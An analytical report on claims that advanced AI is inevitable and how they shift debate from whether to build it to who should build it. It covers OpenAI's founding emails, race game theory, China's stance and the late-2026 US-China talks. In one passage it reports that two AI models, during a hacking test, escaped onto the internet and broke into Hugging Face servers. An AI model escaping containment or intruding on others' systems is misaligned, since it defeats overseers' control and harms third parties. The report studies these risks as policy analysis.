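# Inevitability claims and the shift from whether to build advanced AI to who should build it

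## The argument and the terms needed to follow it

Some people who build artificial intelligence, and many who don't, think a sufficiently advanced system could do enormous harm, even kill everyone. Those who conclude that nobody should build such a system are often told that somebody will build it anyway, so what matters is who does. This reply rests on an *inevitability claim*, the claim that a technology will arrive whatever the person or group being addressed decides. It also replaces the question "Should anyone build this?" with "Who should build this?", a change this report calls *the reframing*. A version of the argument a few sentences long helped start OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT.

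### The email of May 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory at the time. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He guessed that it could hire many of the fifty or so best researchers, and he suggested some kind of nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world while the staff earned startup-like pay. The project would comply with all regulation and actively support it. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

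The two men and several researchers announced OpenAI that December. The exchange came to light through the lawsuit that Musk brought against Altman in 2024, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full from the court record. (The suit failed in May 2026, when the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.)

Altman knew the safety objection well because he had published it. Earlier in 2015, in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people, and to wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal, than to hate them, since most goals could use resources that people need. He compared this to how we wash our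 hands without any ill will towards the bacteria.

An AI like this is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, up to human extinction, as opposed to everyday harms such as a wrong medical answer. Altman's worry did not depend on who owned the machine. An indifferent system would be as deadly if a charity owned it as if Google did, unless the charity had learned to build it differently.

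Altman's remedy at that point, set out in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, was for the US government and all others to regulate the development of such systems by law. He wanted regulators to watch for groups making rapid progress, and he suggested safeguards such as keeping the work on computers with no network connection and requiring a person to approve each round of self-improvement. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the post on 6 March, less than three months before the email. The post already touched on who should build these systems, since Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He also addressed the fear that US rules would let someone abroad get there first, arguing that a little regulation was unlikely to cancel the large head start of American companies. He thanked Dario Amodei,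 among others, for reading drafts. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and took up the same question in essays of 2026.

The posts and the email are consistent, because a person can believe both that governments can slow and steer a technology and that nobody can stop it for good. The change between March and May was in what Altman proposed to do about it.

### The argument in four steps

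Written out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we build it.
2. It will turn out worse if others build it than if we do.
3. Our building it will prevent what the others would do, or improve it.
4. So we should build it.

Altman's version of step 1 is stronger than the argument needs. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity as a whole from developing AI, but the argument requires only that one group could not prevent the technology from arriving by declining to build it. "Inevitable" can refer to either claim, or to several others.

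The phrase "someone other than Google" implies step 2, though the email gives no reason for thinking Google the worse builder. Musk gave one later, in a February 2016 message included in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*. He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, and he attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This fear of concentrated power differs from the fear in Altman's blog post, which is of a machine that escapes everyone's control, including its owner's.

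Step 3 is the one that people usually leave out, and the first two don't yield the conclusion without it. Suppose that a careless firm is about to store explosives in a town, and that nothing a careful firm does will change its mind. Explosives are safer in careful hands. If the careful firm now opens a depot of its own, the town has two depots, and the first is as dangerous as it ever was. Steps 1 and 2 are both true in that town, and still nobody has been given a reason to open the second depot. A reason would appear if the careful firm took away the careless one's customers, say, or if the careless firm copied its locks. (The word "should" in step 4 also assumes that a better result is enough to justify the act, which some moral theories deny.)

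The email hints at how a new laboratory was supposed to change what Google did, but doesn't explain it. Hiring many of the best fifty researchers might have left rivals with fewer of them. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, suggested a different mechanism in answers he drafted for a magazine's fact checker. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

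At least one of Musk's correspondents thought the plan would have the opposite effect. In January 2016 this person, whose name is redacted in the court record, wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and "may increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the most prominent scientist among them, restated the worry fairly. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and if progress at some point becomes very sudden, then open research helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He answered that it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The exchange concerns step 3, whether this laboratory, run in this way, would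 make the outcome better or worse.

*Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview Musk gave ten years later, in which he said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of the field. According to the article, he now thought that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow. Musk is not a neutral witness, since he had just lost his case against OpenAI and runs a competitor to it. But what he described is possible. Even if Google would have gone ahead regardless and been the worse builder, founding OpenAI could still have made matters worse.

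### What the founders discussed next

After Musk agreed to talk, the correspondence turned to how to design the organization that would build the AI. On 24 June 2015 Altman proposed a five-person governing board, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, that would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" wherever that was not obvious. He also wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In a November email that OpenAI has since published, he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

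The June message also mentions a letter on regulation that the two had been planning. Altman now thought it best to wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing it, although a public call for rules had been his main answer in March.

From the autumn on, much of the talk was about keeping up with rivals. Musk wanted to announce a billion dollars in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to the new staff, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the team they were badly outgunned but had "right" on their side. By February 2016 he was pressing his colleagues to instil a high sense of urgency, and warning that without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

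All of this is normal for people starting a company, but the focus had changed since the blog post from the start of 2015, which was about how to prevent a superhuman machine from killing everyone, no matter who made it. A year later, the founders were asking how fast they could move, how far ahead DeepMind was and whether their own motives were better.

### Sincerity, and the chance that the reply is right

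There are grounds for suspecting that the email was a pretext. Altman was writing to a possible backer, and Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, points out that AI companies have an obvious interest in having people see AI as inevitable, since they make their money from its adoption. But Altman was writing privately, with no public to reassure, and he had called the technology a mortal danger before he had a laboratory to defend.

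Conduct that looks hypocritical can also follow from the argument itself. According to SecurityWeek, the judge in the 2026 trial, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, observed that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in exactly the same space. She meant xAI, which he launched in 2023. But anyone who accepts all four steps of the argument will build the technology they fear, and will work harder the more they fear others controlling it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people have treated the risk of misalignment as an argument for racing.

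The reply can also be correct. Other people do sometimes go ahead whatever one does, and it can matter a great deal who they are. Eisikovits, who finds most inevitability talk misleading, grants that the military version "has real purchase" because if China and Russia are developing autonomous weapons driven by AI, the United States has a reason not to fall behind.

The argument has also spread beyond one email. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the benefits are so large, the cost falls every year and the number of builders keeps growing. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail. They concluded, "So we have to get it right," skipping steps 2 and 3. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and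 the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently presented AI as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years off, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

By late 2026, a more modest premise was circulating. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that frontier developers now openly say the work is moving too fast, but that each says it cannot slow down alone. This leaves open whether they could slow down together.

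### Race, baseline, burden of proof, option set

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Google was one in 2015, and OpenAI set out to become another.

Companies like these are often said to be in a *race*, a contest in which the reward goes to whoever arrives first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines an actor as racing if its decisions about AI come mainly from the goal of reaching AGI before anyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Most technologies aren't races because they have no finish line. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that Edison may have "won" electricity, but this only made him rich, and every developed country has electricity today.

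Whether a rival's building gives you a reason to build depends on how dangerous the prize is. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, shows this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build, and building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then adds the possibility that any building at all destroys everything, which costs both players ten. Your own gains and losses come out like this:

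| You / your rival | Building is safe | Building always ends in disaster | Disaster is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If building is safe, you do better by building whether or not your rival does, which is the classic arms race. If disaster is certain, you never gain by building, even if your rival builds. If the chance of disaster is even, your best choice is to do the same as your rival. Grace acknowledges that the numbers are made up, but they show that having a rival does not by itself settle whether to build.

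The *baseline* is what one assumes will happen if a particular agent does not build advanced AI. In Altman's email, the baseline is that Google builds it first. His March post allows for another, in which governments restrain careless developers and American firms keep their lead anyway. A new laboratory looks protective under the first baseline but may seem only to add a competitor under the second.

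The *burden of proof* is the duty to give adequate reasons for one's side or lose to the other by default. In a criminal trial it lies with the prosecution, so a defendant can win without proving anything. Debates about technology have no judge to assign the burden, so people tend to assign it by feel. Grace observes that arguing for slower AI means getting in the way of someone else's project, and so can seem to carry a higher burden than working on one's own project.

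The *option set* is the list of actions that a discussion treats as open. Altman's email rules out a halt and then names two outcomes, that Google builds advanced AI first or that someone else does. Grace's much longer list includes moving money from dangerous research to safer work, restricting the supply of computing power, and having laboratories agree in advance on the conditions under which they would all pause.

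## What is said to be inevitable, and how good the evidence is

In an email of May 2015, Altman predicted that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that Google would do it first unless somebody stepped in. The first prediction has no date or builder, while the second names a company and implies that the matter is fairly urgent. People use the word "inevitable" for both, and for other claims.

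| What someone may mean by "inevitable" | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Somebody will build it at some time | Nature permits such a machine, and people will go on wanting one |
| Somebody will build it soon | Present methods are good enough, and the money, chips and electricity will keep coming |
| Somebody will build it in the dangerous form | Safer designs can't do the jobs that buyers and armies want done |
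| This rival will build it even if we don't | The rival has the means and the will, and nobody can talk it out of the project |

The evidence for the top row is good. Evolution produced the human brain without planning ahead, so engineers who can plan should eventually manage something better. borretti.me's *On Inevitability* (2026) accepts this but objects to the conclusion people draw from it. "Inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and almost anything will happen in that time. It may well be true that humans are unlikely to be the leading intelligence in the universe a million years from now, but it doesn't follow that we should build superintelligence today. The essay compares that inference to saying that a person who is going to die someday might as well die today.

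Borretti proposes attaching a number of years to claims of inevitability. A technology is "n-inevitable" if it is bound to arrive within n years, so a speaker has to say, for instance, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. The speaker then needs evidence about the next five or ten years, and facts about evolution provide little of it.

People also use this evidence to support the claims in the other two rows. The brain is proof that matter can think, but not that the first machine to out-think us must act on its own for months at a time, or that it must belong to Google or China. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) discusses a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to build systems that are autonomous, general or highly intelligent, or perhaps two of these, but never all three. Such systems could still help cure diseases. It is less clear whether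 buyers would settle for them, since a machine that needs no supervision saves more in wages than one that does.

### A conjecture with a condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version of the claim in the top row. Under this conjecture, if efforts to develop science and technology do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not cover when this will happen or who will build the technology. Because it is about capabilities rather than particular machines, it also leaves open whether a given capability will come from a dangerous design or a safer one.

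The condition that efforts do not cease can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, it refers to science and technology as a whole. A ban on superintelligence would not stop chips from getting cheaper or neuroscience from advancing, so the condition would still hold, and the conjecture implies that somebody would eventually build superintelligence despite the ban. On the narrow reading, the condition refers only to efforts towards the capability in question, so the conjecture would not apply to superintelligence if a ban worked. The broad reading counts against a permanent ban, but neither reading rules out a pause of twenty years.

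In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) separate two beliefs, a strong one that AI is bound to transform society and a weak one that it is likely to. They attribute the weak one to Bostrom. In 2009 he wrote that technology could carry us beyond the human condition only if present technological trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible. He thought both were likely but neither was guaranteed.

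Fisher and Severini's first example of the strong version is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge thought we could be more certain that a technological "singularity" would happen than about how it would happen. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to be first because they had so much to gain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further, and they consider his defence of the strong version the most ambitious and influential. He argued that improvement in any single technology levels off, but a successor that improves faster takes its place, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He traced this pattern back to the Big Bang and called its outcome our "destiny".

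Fisher and Severini show that these are views about history as much as about computers, and that an expert on computers has no special authority over them. They also dug up a much older forecast of the same kind. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal output doubled, and predicted that progress would turn into a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. (It didn't, although a reader in late 2026 may feel that he came closer than he deserved to.)

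A forecast can rest on a view of history and still be correct. The paper dates from January 2025, and it has since become harder to doubt that very capable AI is feasible. Borretti, who rejects inevitability, notes that in five years AI went from barely stringing sentences together to committing cybercrime by itself. Such progress is evidence about what engineers can do, but it doesn't help predict whether governments will let them do it.

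### Why "very likely" is not enough

Suppose you are 95% sure that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. If they do, you think there is a 70% chance that it happens within fifteen years, and if it does, a 70% chance that it comes in a dangerous form. You are also 60% sure that, in such a world, the rival you have in mind would build it even if you didn't. These numbers are invented, but each is above 50%, and multiplied together they give about 28%. So you can be almost certain that somebody will build superintelligence and still think that the claim you need for your argument is probably false.

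Some people would raise the last three figures until the answer came to 90%. Even then, the one-in-ten chance that the rival holds back would be worth a lot of effort if the alternative might kill everyone, and the effort may change the odds. Unlike the weather, companies and governments react to forecasts of what they will do, and Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to get there first. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, made a related point in reply to Sharpe, arguing that campaigners who treat a moratorium as unrealistic help to make it so.

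A student choosing a career can reasonably treat a 95% probability as certainty, but a company deciding whether to add a second dangerous project to the world can't. It has to calculate how much a less than certain rival changes the total risk.

### The best case for the premise

Borretti reports the commercial argument that telling people not to build AGI is like asking them to leave a trillion-dollar bill on the pavement. The military argument is even stronger for those who accept it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call it the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its believers expect that AI systems will at some point do most of the research needed to build better AI systems. The country with the best systems would then improve them faster than anyone else could, so a small lead would keep growing. It would use that lead to develop weapons and defences,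 perhaps including a missile shield good enough to make other countries' nuclear weapons useless, until it could disarm its opponents with little harm to itself. People who believe this have a reason to build, and to expect other believers to build too. They also assume that the winner will be able to control its AI systems, but people who raise the safety objection dispute this.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count does not show how many of the programmes could afford to train a leading model.

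Costs are falling, too. The Chinese author Zhou Li describes the latest open models in a September 2026 essay, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), 周 (2026). In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with enough servers can download and run it. A government that later regretted such a release could not recall the copies. Zhou says that models of this kind cost much less than comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth as much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

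A halt to advanced AI development would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but AI is much harder to count, and estimates of what a system can do are often wrong. Even if inspectors could verify a halt, the governments concerned might not accept the monitoring it would take.

Carl Shulman, who has written on AI risk for many years, made much of this case in comments under Sharpe's essay without saying that anything is inevitable. He thinks the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow them, if they believed the danger was serious and made it a priority. But he thinks a government that feared falling behind a foreign competitor would have to be far more convinced of the danger than one with no competitor, which could act on a moderate worry. He thinks an international agreement to delay superintelligence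 is possible, but finds it extremely plausible that there won't be one.

### The case against it

Borretti questions whether something so centralized can be inevitable. Borretti counts in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars for slight progress, a small pool of researchers moves back and forth between them, and they tend to adopt the same methods at about the same time. Borretti argues that nuclear weapons looked far more unstoppable when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them, and that even North Korea managed to build one, whereas only the United States and China are in contention over AI.

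A count of two companies is too low. It leaves out Google, and a test that ranks Moonshot's model fourth suggests that Chinese companies aren't far behind. But the full list would still be short, and those companies depend on a few suppliers. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence as of November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier chip, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

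A government could also intervene through the electricity supply. Zhou reports that many in the industry think power has replaced chips as the tightest limit on growth. In April 2026 OpenAI suspended a project in north-east England that was to hold between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips, because British industrial power cost about four times as much as American power and connecting to the grid could take three to eight years. The case shows how much the data centres used to build frontier AI depend on the public authorities where they are located. It is not an example of restraint, because OpenAI made a business decision about one site and said it would resume when conditions improved.

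The two sides' arguments about cost are compatible. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper every year, even though building next year's best model has been getting more expensive. So the inevitability claim is most convincing for the distant future, when the hardware may be everywhere. It is least convincing for the next few years, when a few governments could still regulate nearly everyone involved, but people who use the claim to justify building now need it to be true of that period.

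Profit is not always enough to get something built, either. Borretti observes that rich countries use permits and consultations to delay many valuable things, including ordinary houses. The essay goes too far in calling nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere, since about thirty countries run reactors. Sharpe concludes that "inevitable" describes a choice, not a physical law, and points to dangerous technologies that states have given up, though that record needs examining case by case. He thinks a full pause is not feasible at the moment, and would rather have governments agree now on the warning signs that should trigger one.

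Borretti's answer to the trillion-dollar bill is that humans wouldn't get to keep it, because superintelligent machines would soon run the economy for themselves. That will persuade only people who already believe in the danger. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Sharpe's essay, thinks the real disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is. He argues that a catastrophe would kill the engineers and investors along with everyone else, so a company that keeps building has judged that the benefits outweigh the risk, rather than pushing the risk onto outsiders. Barnett may underrate how much more the winner gets than everyone else. But if he is even partly right, a rival's behaviour depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the technology is, and one can look for evidence about that.

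### Is China racing?

The rival that people in the United States mention most often is China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the worry in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, which he published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that authoritarians could use it for world conquest. But he wrote that China had a clear path to being competitive "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", so in mid-2024 even he was predicting a race that China had not fully joined.

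In October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded that it was still not clear that the United States and China were racing. China was not obviously talking or acting, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, and neither country showed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States had also repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip sales, which would be odd if it were racing. The three risks in the paper's title are that the United States might lose such a race, that the race might start a war, and that humans might lose control of the winner's superintelligence. The paper also warns that talk of a race could push China into one.

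The paper relies partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge. In his view, the story that China is locked in a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them probably believe it. Others may be inflating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would gain from a competitive policy. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls the theory behind the race plausible, namely that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

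His argument is a good reason to discount the alarm of people who profit from it, but a story that comes from lobbyists can still be true. Evidence from public behaviour also can't rule out a secret programme. Anyone who thinks inspectors could never verify a Chinese halt should be careful about concluding much from the lack of visible signs that China is racing.

Chinese writers do use the language of competition. Zhou's essay says that the major countries all see AI as high ground to seize, that competition between models is intensifying, and that the gap between China and the United States keeps narrowing. But Zhou is writing about rankings, prices and power supply. These are part of a race for customers and industrial strength, and leading it doesn't bring the power to disarm everyone else.

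A country can build advanced AI without being motivated by a race, and the inevitability claim is about what gets built. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects recent statements by the heads of Chinese laboratories on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective.

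This is the most serious evidence against the comforting reading, because self-improvement is the first step in the dominance doctrine and the process many researchers fear most. A company could start it just to cut research costs. Still, stating the aim doesn't show that a company has a working system, and executives have investors and recruits to impress. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but do not yet think much about AI far beyond it. If so, they may be underestimating the danger, which would make them more likely to go ahead but also leave more room to persuade them.

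### What the Party has published

The Chinese state's view of the danger is easier to document than its plans. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during a test of their hacking skills, had escaped onto the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They seem to have been looking for material about the test. The website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, ran a commentary on the incident, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026). Zhong reported a growing view that loss of control was a real risk, blamed the American preference for markets over safety, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

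Beijing responded coolly in September after leading American developers called for a slower pace, judging by the headline of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that month on the dangers of AI. According to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), his chief fear was that deepfakes and influence operations would damage social stability, and he did not mention human extinction.

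The journal itself published a stronger warning on 16 November. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), appeared under the name Qing Yuan, 青原 (2026). It stated that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

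So an official journal has now printed the premise of the safety objection, which shows that at least some people in the Chinese establishment take the danger seriously. The article's recommendations are much milder. It calls for red lines for safety, human control at all times and room for industry to experiment, but not for a slowdown. A follow-up on the journal's website, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a just and reasonable global AI governance system"), repeats the advice that countries should build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That puts joint work on runaway AI some way off. Some readers also take the warning as the journal's own opinion, not as a sign that policy has changed.

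Qing Yuan puts much of the blame on "individual countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and argues that the resulting distrust has blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. This is a standard Chinese complaint about the United States, and it serves China's interest in getting the restricted chips. It also implies that what China will agree to depends on what the United States does.

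### The talks of November 2026

Three days after the article appeared, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September they had agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said they agreed on doing "some joint guardrails".

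Bessent gave the only details. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. As jacquesthibs notes, the published Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little.

An agreement like this restricts how armies use AI, not how powerful an AI anyone may build, and Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. That same week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The talks are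 evidence against the view that China will never agree to any limit, but they are very weak evidence that either government would agree to a halt. Nothing Bessent described would let either side check on the other.

### If the United States stopped

The inevitability claim depends on what China would do if the United States stopped, but most of this evidence concerns what China is doing while the United States builds at full speed. When Beijing rejected the calls for a slowdown in September, the Trump administration was not offering one and was itself arguing against regulation on the ground that competitors might catch up. Beijing's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if the United States, which is ahead, offered to slow down too.

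In the discussion of Sharpe's essay, the commenter Larks described three possible results of one country pausing. The other country might gain such a large lead that it could take more care than anyone can now. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might have to slow down, because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips. Larks suggested imagining that China had credibly paused by itself, listing the benefits, and then asking how many would also follow from an American pause.

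Shulman thought the first two outcomes were possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close and most of the delay to come early, when it would help less. He opposes a pause by the United States alone because a close contest at the end would leave nobody time to work on safety, but he supports a pause that both governments enforce.

The facts about chips and rankings fit either side of this exchange. Bessent says China's own chips are "probably many years behind", although he is defending a policy that depends on their being behind. If he is right, China might continue alone and still take much longer to build advanced AI. The narrowing gap Zhou describes suggests a shorter delay, but a country can catch up quickly by using methods others have already found, and it might progress more slowly once it had to find them itself.

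## How the option of not building drops out of the discussion

Two people can disagree about what would happen if one country stopped building advanced AI only if both think a country might stop. Many conversations never reach that disagreement because the reframing moves them straight to who should build it.

Before the question shifts from whether to build advanced AI to who should build it, a company or government has at least six options. The table shows what would have to be true for a determined rival to take each one away.

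| Course of action | What would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Build now | Nothing about a rival rules this out |
| Build later | The rival finishes during the delay, and finishing first matters a great deal |
| Build a narrower system | It can't do the job, or can't protect anyone from the rival's general one |
| Build jointly | No capable partner would share the work honestly |
| Agree with others not to build | Some capable builder would refuse to sign, or could cheat undetected |
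| Refuse alone | Nothing rules this out, though it may achieve little |

If the inevitability claim is true, it rules out one outcome, in which nobody ever builds the technology, and therefore also a permanent agreement that binds everyone. The other five courses of action are still open, but the reframing limits the discussion to whether we build it or they do.

The other options disappear in stages. When someone objects that nobody should build, the reply is a prediction that somebody will. Anyone who accepts that prediction can reasonably give up on the outcome in which nobody builds. But people then also give up on everything they might have done to bring that outcome about, including things worth doing for other reasons. A treaty that can't prevent superintelligence forever might still delay it by fifteen years, and those years would be useful to anyone trying to make it safe. People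 next drop the options of building later and building something narrower, because in a contest both look like ways of losing. Refusing alone is still discussed, but only as "they build", its expected result.

The two remaining options, "we build" and "they build," aren't alternatives. We could build, but they may build whatever we do, so both sides can end up building, as in the town that ended up with two explosives depots.

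### When a choice between two is false

An argument contains a *false dilemma* if it treats two alternatives as the only ones when there are others. A surgeon who tells a patient to choose between an operation and death isn't posing a false dilemma if no other treatment would work. So to establish that the reply contains one, a critic has to name a third option and show that it is available.

An unlikely option can still be the best one. People who defend the reply usually accept that the other options exist, but they think that an agreement not to build, for example, is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

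Suppose a careful company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it builds now and 30% if it lets a careless rival build instead. Between those two options, it should build. A third option is to spend a year first trying to get everybody to stop. The company thinks this has a one-in-five chance of working, and that success would cut the risk to 2%. If the attempt fails, the company builds with a smaller lead, and the risk is 22%. The risk of trying is then 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 22%, or 18%, which is lower than the 20% risk of building now, so the company should try even though it expects to fail.

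These numbers are invented, and a small change reverses the result. If a failed attempt pushed the risk up to 25%, the total would be 20.4% and the company should build at once. So the reply may be right that an attempt isn't worth making, but the reason would be the risk added by the lost year, which a company never calculates if it has already ruled out the option.

### A question that takes building for granted

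Another defect of the question "Who should build it?" is that it *presupposes* building, so every direct answer takes building for granted. Similarly, if a council asks residents whether the new airport should go north or south of the river, anyone who answers "north" has accepted an airport. Offering more sites wouldn't help residents who want no airport, just as adding an international consortium to the list of possible AI builders wouldn't help people who want no one to build it. Rewording the question as "Who, if anyone, should build it?" helps.

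The wording also turns a prediction into a recommendation. "Who *will* build it?" assumes only that somebody will, while "Who *should* build it?" assumes that somebody should, which the objector denies and the reply never argued for. Someone who believes the prediction can still prefer that the careful company build it if anyone is going to, while thinking that nobody should.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, finds that researchers in the academic ethics of AGI mostly ask how to make such systems pursue goals that fit human values, and so assume that the answer to "Should we build AGI at all?" is yes. This is a little unfair, since a researcher can work on making a machine safe while hoping that nobody builds it. Klotz himself slips into the same assumption when he responds to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who has argued that people should not make machines to which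 they would owe moral duties. He replies that her advice doesn't deal with the case in which development goes ahead regardless.

Some poll questions also leave out the option of not building. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win at AI. But a respondent who wants no country to develop AI further can't say so on that scale, and a low score makes them look like someone who doesn't care who leads. Pew Research Center (2026) put a similar question to 3,488 adults in June, and 22% said that American leadership was not too important or not at all important. That figure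 doesn't show how many of them were indifferent to the race and how many wanted to stop it.

### Who "we" are

The argument starts from the claim that someone will build advanced AI whether or not we do. If "we" means a company, that may well be true. If "we" means the United States, it is less certain, because rivals depend partly on American chips and methods. If "we" means humanity, it is false, because there is nobody else to build it.

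The options also depend on who "we" refers to. A company can refuse, build something narrower, or lobby for a law that binds its competitors. A government can pass that law and negotiate with other governments. Several governments together might be able to sustain a halt. So a company may be right that it can't stop AI, but this isn't evidence about what a legislature can do, and a legislator who says the same thing is making a much bigger claim.

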